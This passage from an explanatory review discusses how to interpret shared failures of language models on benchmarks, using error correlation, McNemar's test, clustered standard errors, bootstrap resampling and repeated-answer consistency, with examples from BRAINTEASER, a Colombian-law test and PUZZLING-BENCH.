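All 15 models missed the same five questions on Colombian law. One depended on a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. The right answers to the other two were "both" and "none", which fits models' general tendency not to choose "None of the above".

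A preference for certain answer letters can also make failures look related. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain letters. The pattern stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Researchers should therefore vary the order of the options before attributing a shared failure to a shared misreading.

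### What shared failures say about a question

When six models all choose "cupid quit", it is tempting to treat this as six independent pieces of evidence about the question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much such evidence is worth. Nine models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their errors had an average correlation φ of about 0.38. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information as k correlated ones is

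n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ)

Nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same error correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The value could differ for riddles or irony, but failures across many models are weaker evidence than they look.

Correlations between pairs of models also can't show how often all of them fail. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions, and every pair has exactly one miss in common. That shared miss could be the same question for all three models, or a different question for each pair, in which case all three never miss the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends counting the questions that every model misses. In a set of open-ended maths problems, 5.2% were missed by every model. None of 130 graduate-level science questions with four options was missed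 by all 52 models. In *VakyArth*, by contrast, four models all failed on about a quarter of the inference items.

People and models sometimes fail on different questions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and AI agents on questions about collections of documents and reported a kappa between them of only 0.06 to 0.24, although some of the agents were about as accurate as people. Studdiford and Lupyan found more similarity in everyday reasoning. Across the types of scenario they tested, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model favoured the right answer. That model was right only 61% of the time, and the most accurate models resembled people less.

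### When is a difference in accuracy real?

On BRAINTEASER's sentence puzzles, the best Mistral model that Panagiotopoulos and colleagues trained got 98 right answers (81.7%), and their RoBERTa-large with WinoGrande training got 94 (78.4%). The standard error, a measure of how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is

√(p (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.817 and n = 120, it is about 3.5 points, slightly more than the difference between the models.

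Because both models answered the same questions, a paired test is more suitable than comparing two standard errors. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each of these questions were equally likely to favour either model. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues don't report this split, but Mistral must have answered four more of these questions correctly than RoBERTa.

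| Only Mistral right | Only RoBERTa right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.45 |

Even the most favourable split doesn't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. McNemar's test requires a split of at least six to none, which has a p-value of 0.03. A lead of less than 5 percentage points on this benchmark therefore can't be statistically significant. On the 96 word puzzles, the smallest lead that can be significant is 6.3 points.

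These calculations still treat the 120 items as unrelated, but they are 40 puzzles in three versions each. A model that misses the original will often miss the rewording too, so the second error adds little information. If ρ is the correlation between results on two versions of the same puzzle, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + 2ρ)

Mistral's published scores imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44 to 0.67 between versions of the same puzzle. This raises the standard error of its score from 3.5 points to between 4.9 and 5.4, the same as for a test with 50 to 65 unrelated items. Counting only puzzles solved in all three versions avoids the problem, but Mistral then leads by just 29 puzzles to 27.

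Another solution is to resample whole groups. For BRAINTEASER, an analyst would draw 40 puzzles at random with replacement, keep the three versions of each together, recalculate the difference between the models, and repeat the process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the difference is. Ding (2026) used this approach in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* on data from 53 people who had run the same models on overlapping sets of questions. Ding resampled the people first and then each person's questions, and checked the main results by resampling the questions instead.

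These tests all compare two particular trained models, so they don't account for randomness in training. Showing that one fine-tuning method is better than another requires several training runs of each. The three teams' DeBERTa scores ranged from 86 to 118 out of 120, which shows how much training can affect the result.

Comparing many models raises the risk of false positives. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and if none differed, about five pairs could still have p-values below 0.05. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* used McNemar's test on all its model pairs and concluded that the models form a few tiers rather than a strict ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of every other model, but the test found no significant differences among Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, which scored between 85.6% and 86.9%.

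### Asking the same question again

A single answer can also misrepresent what a model usually does. In Ding's data, each person asked a model every question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of cases. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about equally accurate.

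Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures how stable its answer is, not whether it is right. If the question is ambiguous, a wrong answer that appears in nearly every try suggests that the model strongly favors one reading, while a wrong answer that appears in only some tries suggests that two readings are nearly tied. But a strong preference for an option's position can also produce a stable answer. Ding found that this preference explained part of the consistency, so repeated tries should also vary the order of the options.

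If a model is right with probability p on each try and its tries are independent, it is right on all k tries with probability p^k. At 97%, it would get eight answers in a row right 78% of the time. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 86% when they had to get every variant right on repeated tries. With four variants, repeated tries require at least eight answers, so 86% is higher than independent errors would predict, and the errors must be partly concentrated on certain questions.

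The test has limited relevance to ambiguity because Kelly and colleagues did not select questions for having two readings. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. If that share also holds for the five best models, they make less than one error of any other kind per 100 answers. This makes widespread trouble with simple text questions unlikely, but a question with a deliberately misleading reading could still cause more errors.

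### Current models on harder puzzles

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from a website where people write puzzles for one another. The puzzles include riddles, wordplay, ciphers and mathematics. The models wrote their own answers, and another model judged most of those that didn't match the reference answer exactly. GPT-6.1 Sol did best with 74.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.1%.

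Sharma and colleagues compared failures on the 193 puzzles for which every model returned an answer. The published counts for the two best models are enough to calculate their error consistency.

| | Claude right | Claude wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT right | 127 | 21 |
| GPT wrong | 12 | 33 |

GPT and Claude both solved or both failed 160 of the 193 puzzles on which no model ran out of time. This is 82.9% agreement, against 61.8% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.55. Of the other 33 puzzles, GPT solved 21 and Claude solved 12. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.16 for this difference, so this subset doesn't establish that GPT is better. GPT's lead is larger on the full set of 255 puzzles, which includes the puzzles that timed out, and these tend to be harder.

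The kappa of 0.55 between models from different companies is nearly as high as the kappa between two runs of GPT. Sharma and colleagues ran GPT and Claude a second time on puzzles whose prompts hadn't changed. Overall accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. For GPT, this implies a kappa of about 0.7 between the two runs, though this figure and the 0.55 come from slightly different sets of puzzles.

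All nine models failed on 17 of the 193 puzzles. Many of these 17 hide a message in the text or require mathematics, which has little to do with choosing between two readings. Only three were labelled as riddles, so all the models failed on 4% of the 75 riddles, compared with 12% of the other puzzles.

One of those three riddles does depend on a double meaning. It describes something that is "gone before you know it" but goes on and on. The reference answer is "pi" or "pie", and both GPT and Claude answered "time". This resembles the shared errors on multiple-choice tests, since both models gave the same plausible answer and missed the pun. But "time" is also a reasonable solution, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer. If "pie" had been one of four options, the models might also have noticed the pun and chosen it.
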